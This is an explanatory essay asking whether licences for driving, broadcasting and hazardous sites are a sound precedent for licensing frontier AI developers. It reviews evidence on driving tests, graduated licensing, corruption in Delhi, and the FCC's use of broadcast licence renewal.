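# Licences for driving, broadcasting and hazardous sites as a precedent for licensing frontier AI

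## What is a licence, and what do its conditions do?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority grants it on conditions and can take it back. Governments require licences for driving on public roads, running radio and television stations, and operating nuclear plants. Since 2023, some legislators and heads of AI companies have proposed licensing the companies that build the most capable AI models, often citing one of these older licences as the example to follow.

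*Best Practice Utility Licencing* (2007), a paper from Western Australia's economic regulator, describes licensing as an exchange in which the government grants a right to carry on an activity, and the holder generally pays a fee and complies with certain conditions. Conditions vary widely, but they commonly include the fee, proof that the applicant can do the activity safely, and a duty to keep the authority informed.

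### Licences and their neighbours

Governments have other ways of dealing with a risky activity, and people often run them together with licensing.

Registration is a duty to tell an authority who you are and what you do, without needing its permission. Setting up a company is a common example. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Model Registries* that a company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that anyone with a grievance, including the state, knows whom to sue. The registrar does not judge whether the company will be any good.

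Certification leaves an activity open to everybody. *A Review of Occupational Regulation and its Impact* (Forth, Bryson and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of British hairdressers, who may apply to the Hairdressing Council for a certificate of competence but may also cut hair without one. But taxi drivers and gas installers may not work without a licence.

Approval regulation applies to a product rather than a person. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI this way, defines it as a regime in which a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of experiments. New medicines are the familiar example, and the proposal recounts how the United States came to regulate them this way. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked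 the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not the toxicity. The liquid contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A toxicity test would have prevented the deaths, but it is not obvious that licensing the firm's chemists would have.

Liability applies after harm occurs. A shopkeeper, for example, needs no permission to mop the floor but must pay a customer who slips on it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability is enough. It works well where the people running a risk understand it better than officials do, and it is cheap to administer because courts are involved only when harm occurs. It works badly where the person responsible could not pay for the full damage, or where victims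 may never sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who hurt them. Shavell concluded that activities with significant health or environmental hazards should be directly constrained. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and some people who cause harm are never sued.

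The legal name of a scheme is a poor guide to how it works. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, point out that the definition of "license" in the US Administrative Procedure Act covers certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and memberships. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, observe that American pesticide "registration" is in substance a licence, since the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before registering it. It is safer to ignore the name and ask whether someone may begin before the authority has agreed, and whether the authority can later make them stop.

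A licence can attach to a person (a plumber), a product (a car) or a place (a bar), according to PwC's *A best practice approach to designing and reviewing licensing schemes* (2013), guidance for a regulator in New South Wales. The guidance also separates permission licences, which anyone who qualifies can have, from privilege licences, which the authority limits in number, as it may for commercial fishing.

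### What the conditions are for

PwC treats licensing as a last resort because a legislature can set rules of conduct, and even rules about qualifications, in ordinary law and prosecute whoever breaks them, without requiring a licence. It therefore considers a licence justified only where the government wants to limit the amount of an activity, or needs the things a licence supplies besides rules: information about who is active, money for oversight, and a penalty that falls on the right to operate.

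Funding a regulator from fees paid by those it regulates is called cost recovery. The economic argument for it is that the price of an activity should include the cost of policing it. The fees also have to pay for monitoring and enforcement, because if they cover only the processing of applications, the scheme exists to fund its own paperwork, a justification PwC rejects as circular. Privilege licences are different because their holders gain from the absence of competitors, and the government can charge for that gain, for instance by auction. Fees also help the authority keep a current list of who is active, since licence holders confirm their name and address each time they pay, every few years. Anyone who is active but not on the list is breaking the law by that fact alone.

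Requiring proof of competence keeps out people who cannot do the activity safely, before they have hurt anybody. The proof may be a test, a qualification or a period of supervised experience. Forth and colleagues explain that, in theory, some people who fall below an occupation's standard leave, and the rest train until they reach it. This assumes that the standard is related to safety and stays relevant. Drivers typically pass the test once and never repeat it. PwC thinks this is right where little changes, but that an authority may have to reassess licence holders where new technology alters the skills they need.

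A test shows what an applicant could do on one day, while reports tell the authority what the licence holder did afterwards. The authority can use them to enforce the existing rules and to write better ones. PwC advises regulators to ask about outcomes, such as injuries, complaints or discharges of pollutants, before they ask how many staff a firm employs or how many products it sold. For dangerous activities, the most important report is the incident report, a notice sent to the regulator within a set time after something dangerous happens or nearly happens. Reports are useless if nobody reads them, and in that case either the duty to report was unnecessary or the authority is neglecting its job.

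These conditions would have little force if the authority could not withdraw the licence. An unpaid fee would be an ordinary debt. A company that dismissed its safety staff the week after an inspection would still have passed it, and one that hid an accident would risk a fine, which a rich firm can treat as a cost of doing business. When the authority can suspend or cancel the licence, a company that breaks any of these conditions risks losing its whole business. The authority can also act before anyone is hurt. PwC gives the example of dangerous goods, where general legal remedies cannot secure compliance before an accident, and an uncorrected safety fault may lead to one.

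One reason not to license everything is the harm to competition, which Guha and colleagues stress. They cite a median of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug or biological agent to market, a figure that covers research as well as regulation, and they expect established firms to bear such burdens more easily than newcomers. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

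### What there would be to license

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a developer makes one. The developer secures the use of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The model begins as a set of random numbers with no abilities. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts the numbers until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The finished numbers, called weights, form a computer file. To deploy the model, the developer either gives customers access through a website or another program, or publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

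A government could require a training licence, which permits a developer to start a large training run, or a deployment licence, which permits it to put the trained model into use. Smith argues that controls on deployment alone would come too late, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before the developer released it.

Calls for such licences date from 2023. Guha and colleagues record that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee that May, and that Microsoft also called for it. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that deploy advanced models.

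### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the argument from older licences to a new one has four premises:

1. Frontier AI is a dangerous activity.
2. Licensing made similar activities safer.
3. It did so through the conditions: the fee, the proof of competence and the duty to report, with withdrawal behind them.
4. Frontier AI resembles those activities in the respects that made the conditions work.

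If all four hold, a licence with the same conditions should make frontier AI safer. An argument based only on danger (cars are dangerous and governments license drivers, so governments should license AI) would support a licence for anything dangerous, including things no licence could control.

Some people dispute the danger. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and got worrying answers, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Their finding covers only the chatbots of 2023, not later ones. They also argue that if the harm has to pass through a laboratory able to make pathogens, controls on laboratories might prevent more of it than controls on models, and this argument has held up better.

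Licensing does not necessarily make an activity safer. Forth and colleagues reviewed research on licensed occupations, most of it American, and reported that licences generally raised wages and prices without improving the quality of service overall. This does not show that licences fail for cars or reactors, since service quality is different from accident rates, but it does mean that each precedent needs its own evidence. *Certified Safe*, a proposal published in August 2024, cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. Pilots' licences, approval of aircraft designs and the airlines' own interest in avoiding crashes presumably all contributed, and the low number of deaths does not show how much each one mattered.

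A licence can exist without its conditions having any effect. Britain began to license security guards in 2003. Forth and colleagues found that the guards' wages rose, but earlier research suggested that the training standard was too low, or the training too hard to get, to make them much more skilled. Licensing of care organisations, which began in 2005, worked better. Care workers' qualifications and training rose compared with those of similar workers outside the scheme. Both schemes were called licensing, but they differed at least partly in what they required.

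Frontier AI differs from driving in many ways, most of them irrelevant here. The comparison depends on the features that licence conditions need in order to work, and we can identify five from the purposes of those conditions. Different conditions need different features. A fee needs little more than somebody to pay it, so it could carry over to AI even if proof of competence did not.

Licensing requires an identifiable operator, a person or company that holds the licence, answers for it and can lose it. *Certified Safe* is optimistic about meeting this requirement, because few companies can afford to train a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues expect the number of such companies to grow as methods spread and smaller models catch up with larger ones.

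The authority also has to know what kind of harm it is guarding against. Road accidents were familiar before driving tests existed. A frontier model has no fixed task, and its makers may not know all its uses when they finish it, so a regulator is unsure what the conditions should prevent.

Proof of competence also requires a test that predicts safe conduct. Guha and colleagues note that car crash tests are informative because they imitate crashes on real roads. In January 2024, Smith judged that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy". Developers also update their models after release, so the model in use may differ from the one that passed the test.

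Licence holders can report only the harm they know about. A collision leaves a wreck and usually a witness. But when a model helps someone write a fraudulent letter, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the developer may never find out that anyone was harmed.

Withdrawing a licence also has to stop the activity. Police can take a driver off the road, and a company that lost a deployment licence could shut down the service its customers use to reach the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut it down this way, because copies on other people's machines keep working whatever happens to the licence.

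## How does driver licensing work, and does it make roads safer?

Britain licensed drivers for three decades before it tested them. The *Motor Car Act 1903* made it an offence to drive a motor car on a public highway without a licence. The local council had to grant one to any resident who paid five shillings, unless the law disqualified them, for example because they were under 17. The licence lasted a year, and drivers had to show it when a police constable asked. Owners also had to register each car, for twenty shillings, and display its number.

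The British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* describes the first licences as purely a means of identifying vehicles and drivers. Issuing them was close to registration, since the council had no power to judge an applicant. But a court that convicted someone of a driving offence could suspend the licence for as long as it saw fit and bar the driver from getting another, except for a first or second offence of merely speeding. It also had to record the conviction on the licence and send the council a copy. After an accident, a driver had to stop and, if asked, give a name and address. This was a rudimentary duty to report, though to whoever asked rather than to an authority.

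The Road Traffic Act 1934 introduced a driving test. It was voluntary from March 1935 and became compulsory that June for everyone who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934. People who held a licence before then never had to take it. There were no test centres, so examiners met candidates at railway stations and car parks for a half-hour test that cost seven shillings and sixpence. About 246,000 people applied and 63% passed. The trade magazine Commercial Motor, in *Those Driving Tests*, estimated that about 418,000 people would need testing, with another 40,000 or so applying each month. It reported that the government had appointed 250 examiners, each expected to test no more than about 16 people a day. At that rate, the examiners would have needed more than 100 working days to clear the backlog, even if nobody failed and nobody new applied.

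### Why road deaths cannot settle the question

According to *History of road safety*, 7,343 people died on Great Britain's roads in one year in the mid-1930s, when there were 2.4 million vehicles. In 2008 there were 2,538 deaths and 26.5 million vehicles, so deaths per vehicle had fallen by about 97%. The driving test may have contributed to this fall, but these figures alone don't show that it did.

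The test's effect is hard to isolate because so much else changed, some of it in the same year. The 1934 Act also introduced a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas, where there had been no general limit since 1930, and Heritage Calling (2021), a history blog, notes that it increased the penalties for reckless driving. London had 219 pedestrian crossings in July 1934, and Commercial Motor's *The Road Traffic Act, 1934, Now Law* (1934) reported proposals for 1,786 more. Speedometers and safety glass became compulsory in 1937. The test applied only to new drivers, so in its first years most drivers had never taken it, and any effect on total deaths would have been small.

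The government stopped testing drivers when war broke out in 1939 and did not resume until November 1946. This pause is a poor natural experiment because the war also brought fuel rationing and changed who was driving and where. To learn whether licensing works, we need studies that compare similar drivers under different rules.

### Getting and keeping a British licence today

A learner first buys a provisional licence, which allows driving only with "L" plates on the car and an experienced driver alongside. *DVSA Driving Test Fees 2026*, an independent cost guide, lists the price as £34 online or £43 by post.

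The theory test comes next and costs £23. Auto Trader, a car sales site, says candidates must answer 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, then watch 14 video clips of road scenes and score at least 44 out of 75 for spotting hazards as they develop. The practical test, a drive on public roads with an examiner, costs £62 on a weekday and £75 at other times, according to the government's page on *Driving test costs*. The official fees for a full licence therefore total at least £119, before any lessons.

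Many people fail their driving tests. The RAC's *UK driving test data page* gives a theory pass rate of 45% for 2024–25, down from 65% in 2007–08. The comparison site NimbleFins reported in March 2026 that candidates had passed 919,151 of the latest 1,856,172 practical tests, or 49.5%. Those who fail can try again after a short wait. *Driving Tests* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists 900,260 first attempts in 2024–25, 452,154 second attempts and 487,403 third or later ones, so slightly more than half of all tests were retakes. So for most people who fail, the test delays getting a licence and gives them a reason to practise, but doesn't permanently stop them from driving.

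A full licence lasts until the age of 70, after which drivers must renew it every three years. To renew, they declare that they are fit to drive but take no new test. Drivers must themselves tell the licensing agency if they develop a medical condition that could make them unsafe, such as epilepsy. The authorities learn about bad driving mostly from the police and the courts. Offences bring penalty points, and a driver who collects 12 within three years usually loses the right to drive for at least six months. Since 1997, a stricter rule has applied to new drivers, who lose their licence if they get six points within two years and must pass both tests again. Courts can also order a disqualified driver to take an extended practical test, which costs twice the normal fee.

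### The queue for the test

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, is supposed to cover its costs through fees, but the fees fall short. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), a weekday test cost the agency about £86, while the £62 fee had not changed since 2009. The agency had been trying to raise the fee since 2018. A shortfall of £24 on each of 1.83 million tests produced a deficit of £44 million in 2024–25.

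Learners were also waiting an average of 22 weeks for a test in September 2025, compared with about five weeks in February 2020. Along with the low fee, the causes included the pandemic, which had prevented about 1.1 million tests, and a 43% rise since then in the number of people passing the theory test. The agency also could not hire and keep enough examiners. It filled fewer than half the posts in all but one of its completed recruitment campaigns, and about 14% of its examiners left in a single year. In 2025–26 it provided 2.2 million practical tests, well above its target, but DVSA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) still gives a wait of 21.5 weeks.

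The shortage led resellers to grab test slots with automated programs, and some learners paid up to £500 for one, several times the official fee. The extra money went to the resellers, and none of it paid for examiners. The National Audit Office also found that learners were booking tests before they were ready because they feared waiting months for another. When there are too few examiners, requiring proof of competence delays good drivers as well as bad ones.

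### Does a driving test pick out safe drivers?

Ratz (1978), in *An Evaluation of the California Drive Test in Theme and Variation*, examined whether a harder driving test would produce safer drivers. The study followed 36,000 people applying for a first licence in California. One group took the standard test. A second also had to park parallel to the kerb and was marked more severely. A third took a test about twice as long, with much more driving in dense traffic. Half of each harder-test group failed at the first attempt. Over the following year, the three groups did not differ significantly in accidents or traffic convictions. The harder tests would also have cost more to run, so Ratz recommended against them.

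The result is evidence against making a test harder, but little evidence about whether to have one, since all three groups faced some test. It also depends on the groups having been similar at the start. Those who failed could practise and retake the test, so the people who eventually got licences may have differed little from group to group. Crashes are rare for any one driver, so a single year of records could miss a small benefit.

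The evidence for training is no better. Roberts (2001), a systematic review of driver education in schools, found no evidence that it reduces crashes. In one of the trials, 16% of the students who took the course later crashed, compared with 14.5% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the courses did get teenagers their licences sooner, which put them on the road at a more dangerous age. A newer trial in Pennsylvania plans to assign 999 learners at random to professional lessons, online training in spotting hazards, or a control course. Its protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, notes that American states with compulsory training have lower crash rates among new drivers, but that no rigorous controlled studies have established why. It also notes that crash risk peaks immediately after people get their licence.

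### The Delhi experiment

A licence is good evidence of driving skill only if applicants are properly tested. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that ran from October 2004 to April 2005 and followed 822 men in Delhi who wanted a licence to drive a car. The researchers randomly assigned the men to three groups. They offered the bonus group 2,000 rupees, about a third of the average monthly pay of those with jobs, for getting a permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one, one day more than the legal minimum wait. The lesson group got up to 15 free driving lessons. The comparison group got neither, though everyone was paid for taking part.

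The rules required applicants to pass a driving test at the transport office, but about 70% of those in the comparison group who got a licence had never taken it. They usually avoided the test by hiring an agent, an informal go-between who dealt with the officials. Only 12% of people who used an agent took the test, compared with nearly everyone who didn't use one. Successful applicants in the comparison group spent an average of 1,127 rupees, while the official fees were 450 rupees.

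The researchers then gave the new licence holders a surprise driving test of their own. A driving school ran it, and its examiners did not know which group anyone belonged to. They began with basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, and refused to take anyone who got them wrong out on the road. These were the failures:

| Group | What it was offered | Licence holders who failed the surprise test |
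|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing extra | 61% |
| Bonus | Cash for a quick licence | 69% |
| Lesson | Free driving lessons | 11% |

So most licence holders outside the lesson group could not answer basic questions about the controls of a car. The bonus group was 28 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, and got it 18 days faster, but its members had not learned to drive any better. The gap between 61% and 69% is small enough to be chance. The lesson group could drive much better, but this barely improved its members' chances of getting a licence. Of the applicants who started by taking the official test, about 35% failed, and the failure rate was unrelated to how well they drove. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials were failing people arbitrarily so that they would go to an agent.

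The researchers also sent actors with different stories to agents. Agents were willing to get a licence for people who said they had no time to learn to drive, and charged them no more than anyone else. But they often turned away people who could not prove their age or address, and almost none could get round the 30-day wait. Corruption therefore did most damage to the driving requirement, the only one that was about safety. The researchers' explanation is that a supervisor can later check a birth certificate or a date, but cannot check whether someone could drive on the day, at least until there is an accident.

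The experiment shows that a country can have a test in law, collect the fees and issue the licences while the test screens out almost nobody. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about agents. Because the experiment measured skill and not crashes, it does not show how many deaths and injuries resulted from the missing tests, or that a properly run test would have made Delhi's roads safer. Some of those who failed may have learned to drive before driving alone.

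### Graduated licensing

The best evidence that driver licensing can prevent crashes comes from graduated licensing, which lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. Learners may drive only under supervision. At the next stage, before they get a full licence, they may drive alone, but typically not late at night or with several young passengers. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states have since adopted some version.

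*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The studies compared crash rates before and after a scheme began, or between places with and without one. Crash rates fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, they fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across the five studies that measured this, and crashes causing injury fell by a median of 21%. The schemes differed too much to combine the results into one estimate or to identify which restrictions mattered most. A later review, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, combined five studies and found a 19% reduction in accidents, but rated the evidence as low quality.

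None of the studies in the Cochrane review was a randomised trial, because governments bring in these laws for everyone at once. But the results point the same way in several countries, and the laws have an obvious way of preventing crashes, since they keep teenagers from driving late at night with a car full of friends.

In Wisconsin, crash rates fell by 13.8% among 16-year-olds and 6.2% among 17-year-olds after graduated licensing began. But *Graduated driver licensing in Wisconsin* found no significant change in how likely these drivers were to be at fault when they crashed, and attributed the fall to less exposure to risk, not safer driving. Keeping inexperienced drivers out of dangerous situations saves lives whether or not it makes them better drivers, but the benefit may not last once the restrictions end.

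*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared fatal crashes across US states from 1986 to 2007. In states that restricted both night driving and passengers, 16-year-olds had about 26% fewer fatal crashes than in states without graduated licensing, but 18-year-olds had about 12% more. Over the whole group aged 16 to 19, the study found no clear reduction. It could not determine why crashes rose among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when the rules in most states no longer applied, and then started driving alone with little practice. Others may have missed experience they would otherwise have gained at 16.

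If people avoid the rules by waiting until they are too old to be covered, one remedy is to apply the rules to older beginners too. Australian schemes typically cover all new drivers under 25 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). In 2007 Queensland also began requiring 100 hours of supervised driving, which addresses the lack of practice directly.

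### People who drive without a licence

Some people drive without a valid licence. In the United States, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, found in *Unlicensed to Kill* (2011) that nearly one in five fatal crashes from 2007 to 2009 involved such a driver. This figure includes people who had never held a licence and people whose licence a court or agency had suspended or cancelled. These drivers did not necessarily cause the crashes. Where they did, the lack of a licence may not have been the reason, since people who drive after losing a licence are likely to be reckless in other ways.

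A driver who loses their licence can still physically drive. A car starts for anyone with the key, and the police catch an unlicensed driver only if they happen to stop the car. Licensing works on the roads because most people comply, and because those who don't are each driving only one car. An AI developer that ignored a licensing law could do harm on a larger scale, though it might also be easier to find.

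### What makes a driving test workable

The driving test has weaknesses, but a government can run it. It examines the person who will be driving afterwards, on a standard task that resembles what the licence permits. Examiners in Leeds and Cardiff can ask for much the same things, and both assess driving in a real car on a real road. It is much less clear what a comparable test of a frontier model would be.

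Driver licensing also benefits from the large number of tests. Britain runs about two million a year, so the authority can see how pass rates change, and examiners get plenty of practice at recognising dangerous drivers. No single decision matters very much, because an examiner who wrongly passes someone lets through only one bad driver, whom the police may later catch.

Above all, governments count crashes and can match them to drivers. California used this data to learn within a year that its longer and stricter tests had made no measurable difference, and researchers used it to discover that graduated licensing worked for 16-year-olds and might be failing 18-year-olds. Counting would have been of little use if crashes had been too rare or too catastrophic for a regulator to wait for them.

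## Why are broadcasters licensed, and how has the licence been used?

Governments license broadcasters mainly because stations interfere with one another. If two stations in the same town transmit on the same frequency, listeners hear a jumble of both, so someone has to decide who uses which frequency, even when every station's staff are competent. Safety is a weaker reason for licensing here than it is for driving, because a badly run station rarely hurts anybody.

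Danger was a secondary reason for licensing. The United States regulated radio on ships in 1910 and began licensing stations in 1912, according to White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*. Congress passed the licensing law four months after the Titanic sank, when people had good reason to worry that interference would drown out a distress call.

### How the United States came to license stations

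The Radio Act of 1912 made it a misdemeanour to transmit without a licence from the secretary of commerce. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, explains that Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind and gave the secretary too little power to refuse applicants. This weakness mattered much more in the early 1920s, when stations began broadcasting speech and music to the public.

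Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, refused to renew Intercity Radio's licence because no frequency was free. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act let Hoover grant licences but not deny them. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission* explains that he could only find Intercity the frequency that would cause the least interference. Bethel University's case summary, *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, notes that the court relied partly on a senator's statement that issuing licences was "compulsory".

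The government then lost its control over frequencies as well. Zenith Radio's licence allowed it to broadcast only two hours a week, and the government prosecuted the company for transmitting outside those terms in December 1925. A federal court in Illinois ruled in 1926 that the Act gave the secretary no power to impose such limits. Hoover now had to license every qualified applicant and could not hold any of them to a frequency, so the licence was little more than a registration.

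Kirkpatrick, a media historian, describes the airwaves of the period as a "cacophonous tower of Babel". Stations were already interfering with each other before the Zenith ruling, which took away the government's means of dealing with the problem.

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, whose main tasks, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927*, were to license broadcasters and reduce interference. The United States already had radio licences, but the Act let the commission refuse one and make a station keep to its terms. In 1934 Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations today.

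The 1927 Act also required stations to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress took from public utility law, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Licence renewal depended on how well a station had done this. People have argued about what the phrase means since the Act passed, because engineers cannot measure service to the public interest as they can measure whether a station keeps to its frequency.

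### Could property rights have done the same job?

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government could sell rights to frequencies instead of choosing who got them. He pointed out that scarcity, the usual justification for licensing, applies to most resources, including land, and that people normally get them by paying. Each right would cover the use of a frequency in a particular area, and the courts would deal with trespassers. An Illinois court had already settled a similar dispute in 1926, when it ordered a station that had moved too close to the Chicago Tribune's frequency to move away because the Tribune had been there first.

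Coase also thought regulators should try to get the most value out of the spectrum (the range of radio frequencies) rather than minimise interference (Essential Scholars, 2023). Suppose a station would gain $100,000 from a stronger transmitter, while its neighbour would lose $30,000 because some listeners could no longer hear it. A regulator trying to minimise interference would forbid the transmitter. If the neighbour owned the right to a clear signal, it could sell that right to the station for $50,000, and both would be better off. Government allocation is inefficient unless property rights would bring smaller net benefits, according to the test in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009).

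Policymakers ridiculed the idea of selling rights to radio frequencies. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* recounts that Congress did not let the FCC auction licences until 1993, and even then excluded radio and television. One reason Hazlett gives is that regulators had a special interest in influencing broadcasting. A station that owned its frequency outright would have had less to fear from them.

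Wi-Fi complicates the case for selling all spectrum. Routers share frequencies that nobody owns, and households can run them without a licence because manufacturers have to keep the signal weak. If every household had to buy its own piece of spectrum, the bargaining would probably cost more than the interference. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that Coase's reasoning supports a mix of licensed and unlicensed spectrum. It also argues that Coase was a pragmatist, and that people who cite him to oppose all unlicensed use have misread him.

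Coase's alternative also depends on who suffers the harm. Interference mostly hurts other stations, which soon notice it, can usually find out who is responsible, and can bargain or sue. People living near a reactor cannot easily do any of this before an accident, and afterwards the operator may be unable to pay, a case in which Shavell thought liability would fail. Coase's argument is therefore much stronger against broadcast licences than against licences for dangerous activities.

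### What a station has to do today

Anyone who wants to open a television station first needs a construction permit. In April 2025 this cost $4,755 if there was no auction for the frequency, according to CustomsMobile's *Schedule of charges for applications and other filings for media services*, a copy of the federal rules. After building the station, the applicant paid $425 for the licence and had to show that the station matched the permit. A major change later required another permit, so a station could not get approval for one transmitter and then switch to a very different one. Renewing the licence cost $370.

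Stations also pay an annual regulatory fee. The FCC's *Review of the Commission's Assessment and Collection of Regulatory Fees* (2026) says these fees must recover the agency's costs. Radio Ink's *Radio Fees Rise as FCC Rejects Broadcasters' Relief Bids* reports that Congress set the total for 2026 at $416.1 million, and other licence holders pay much of it. A television station's share depends on how many people live within reach of its signal. Late payers owe a 25% penalty and can eventually lose their licences, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *Broadcast FY 2026 Regulatory Fees Due by September 24, 2026* (2026).

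Cost recovery gets harder when there are few licence holders. The fee for a satellite earth station rose by 44.2% in 2026, to $2,970, because fewer licence holders had to cover higher costs.

Applicants must also be fit to hold a licence, but fitness depends little on skill at broadcasting. The FCC considers their character, including whether they have committed serious crimes or lied to the commission. Federal law restricts foreign ownership, and FCC rules limit how many stations one company may own.

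Stations have many duties once they are on the air. *Finding the Angel of the Public Interest* (Trusty, 2026), a speech by an FCC commissioner, mentions captions, emergency alerts, fair employment and equal opportunities for political candidates, among others. Stations also keep a public file that anyone can inspect, which includes lists of local issues and the programmes that covered them, and a record of any free airtime given to candidates. Viewers and listeners can use the file to tell the FCC how well a station is serving them, so the FCC does not have to watch every station itself. The FCC does enforce the rules on these files. A letter to Congress from its chairman, Brendan Carr (2026), describes an AM radio company that repeatedly broke the rules on its online file. The FCC decided to renew the company's licence only for a short term.

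A full licence lasts eight years. Members of the public can petition the FCC to deny its renewal, but the commission rarely takes a licence away.

Amateur radio operators are hobbyists who talk to one another over the air. Unlike broadcasters, they have to pass an exam on radio technology and the rules. The entry-level exam has 35 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 26, and people who want to use more frequencies take harder ones. The licence application costs $35, according to CustomsMobile. Proof of competence matters most when a licence leaves important choices to its holder. An amateur can build a transmitter at home and choose any frequency within the permitted bands, so avoiding interference depends on what the operator knows. The FCC fixes a broadcaster's frequency, power and location in advance, so it has less need to examine whoever runs the station.

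### How renewal gives the government a hold over speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from licensing newspapers, but the Supreme Court has let the government license broadcasters because there are not enough frequencies for everyone who wants one.

In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the broadcaster NBC challenged FCC rules that restricted its contracts with local stations, partly on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that the government had to turn some licence applicants away, and could do so in the public interest. But it added that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose among applicants by their political views. The rules also forced NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC.

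*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) went further. A station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to allow such replies and to present competing views on controversial issues. The Court upheld these requirements, holding that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987 but still relies on the Court's reasoning about scarcity. That reasoning looks weaker now that people can get news and comedy from cable channels, podcasts and streaming services, none of which have the same obligations.

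President Donald Trump made Carr chairman of the FCC in 2025. That September, after Carr publicly threatened action, ABC suspended the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel for several days over remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In March 2026 Carr warned stations running "hoaxes and news distortions" that they would lose their licences if they did not change course, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC's Carr Threatens Broadcast Licenses Over News Coverage* (2026).

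On 27 April 2026, Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke. The next day the FCC (2026) ordered ABC's eight stations to apply within 30 days for licence renewals that were not due until at least 2028. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that an FCC rule allows the commission to demand an early application when this is "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation, but that before April 2026 it had not used this power for more than 50 years.

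Carr's letter sets out the commission's defence. Since March 2025, more than a year before the order, the FCC had been investigating whether Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated by race and sex in employment. It had twice demanded documents and found Disney's answers deficient. Disney was not the only target, since the FCC had called in the licences of another company, Bridge News, the day before. Carr also argued that Congress requires the FCC to check that stations serve the public interest, and that broadcasters accept this duty in return for using the public airwaves. In July, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) quoted him describing this as "a deal with the American people".

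Carr accuses Democrats of doing the same thing. Under President Biden, the FCC considered a petition to take away a Philadelphia Fox station's licence over material the petitioners said had run on the separate Fox News cable channel. FCC staff later dismissed the petition. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ordered the commission to respond to campaigners who want it to reconsider, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. Whatever the merits of either case, the petition suggests that people in both parties see a broadcast licence as a way to punish coverage they dislike.

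ABC's New York station filed its renewal application under protest, arguing in WABC-TV's *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* that the FCC could learn everything in the application by other means. Disney sued in August, and on 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review, calling it "not a close case". She found that the FCC had probably retaliated against ABC for protected speech, and counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. The government had argued that the lawsuit was premature because the FCC had not refused to renew anything. AliKhan replied that the early review was enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

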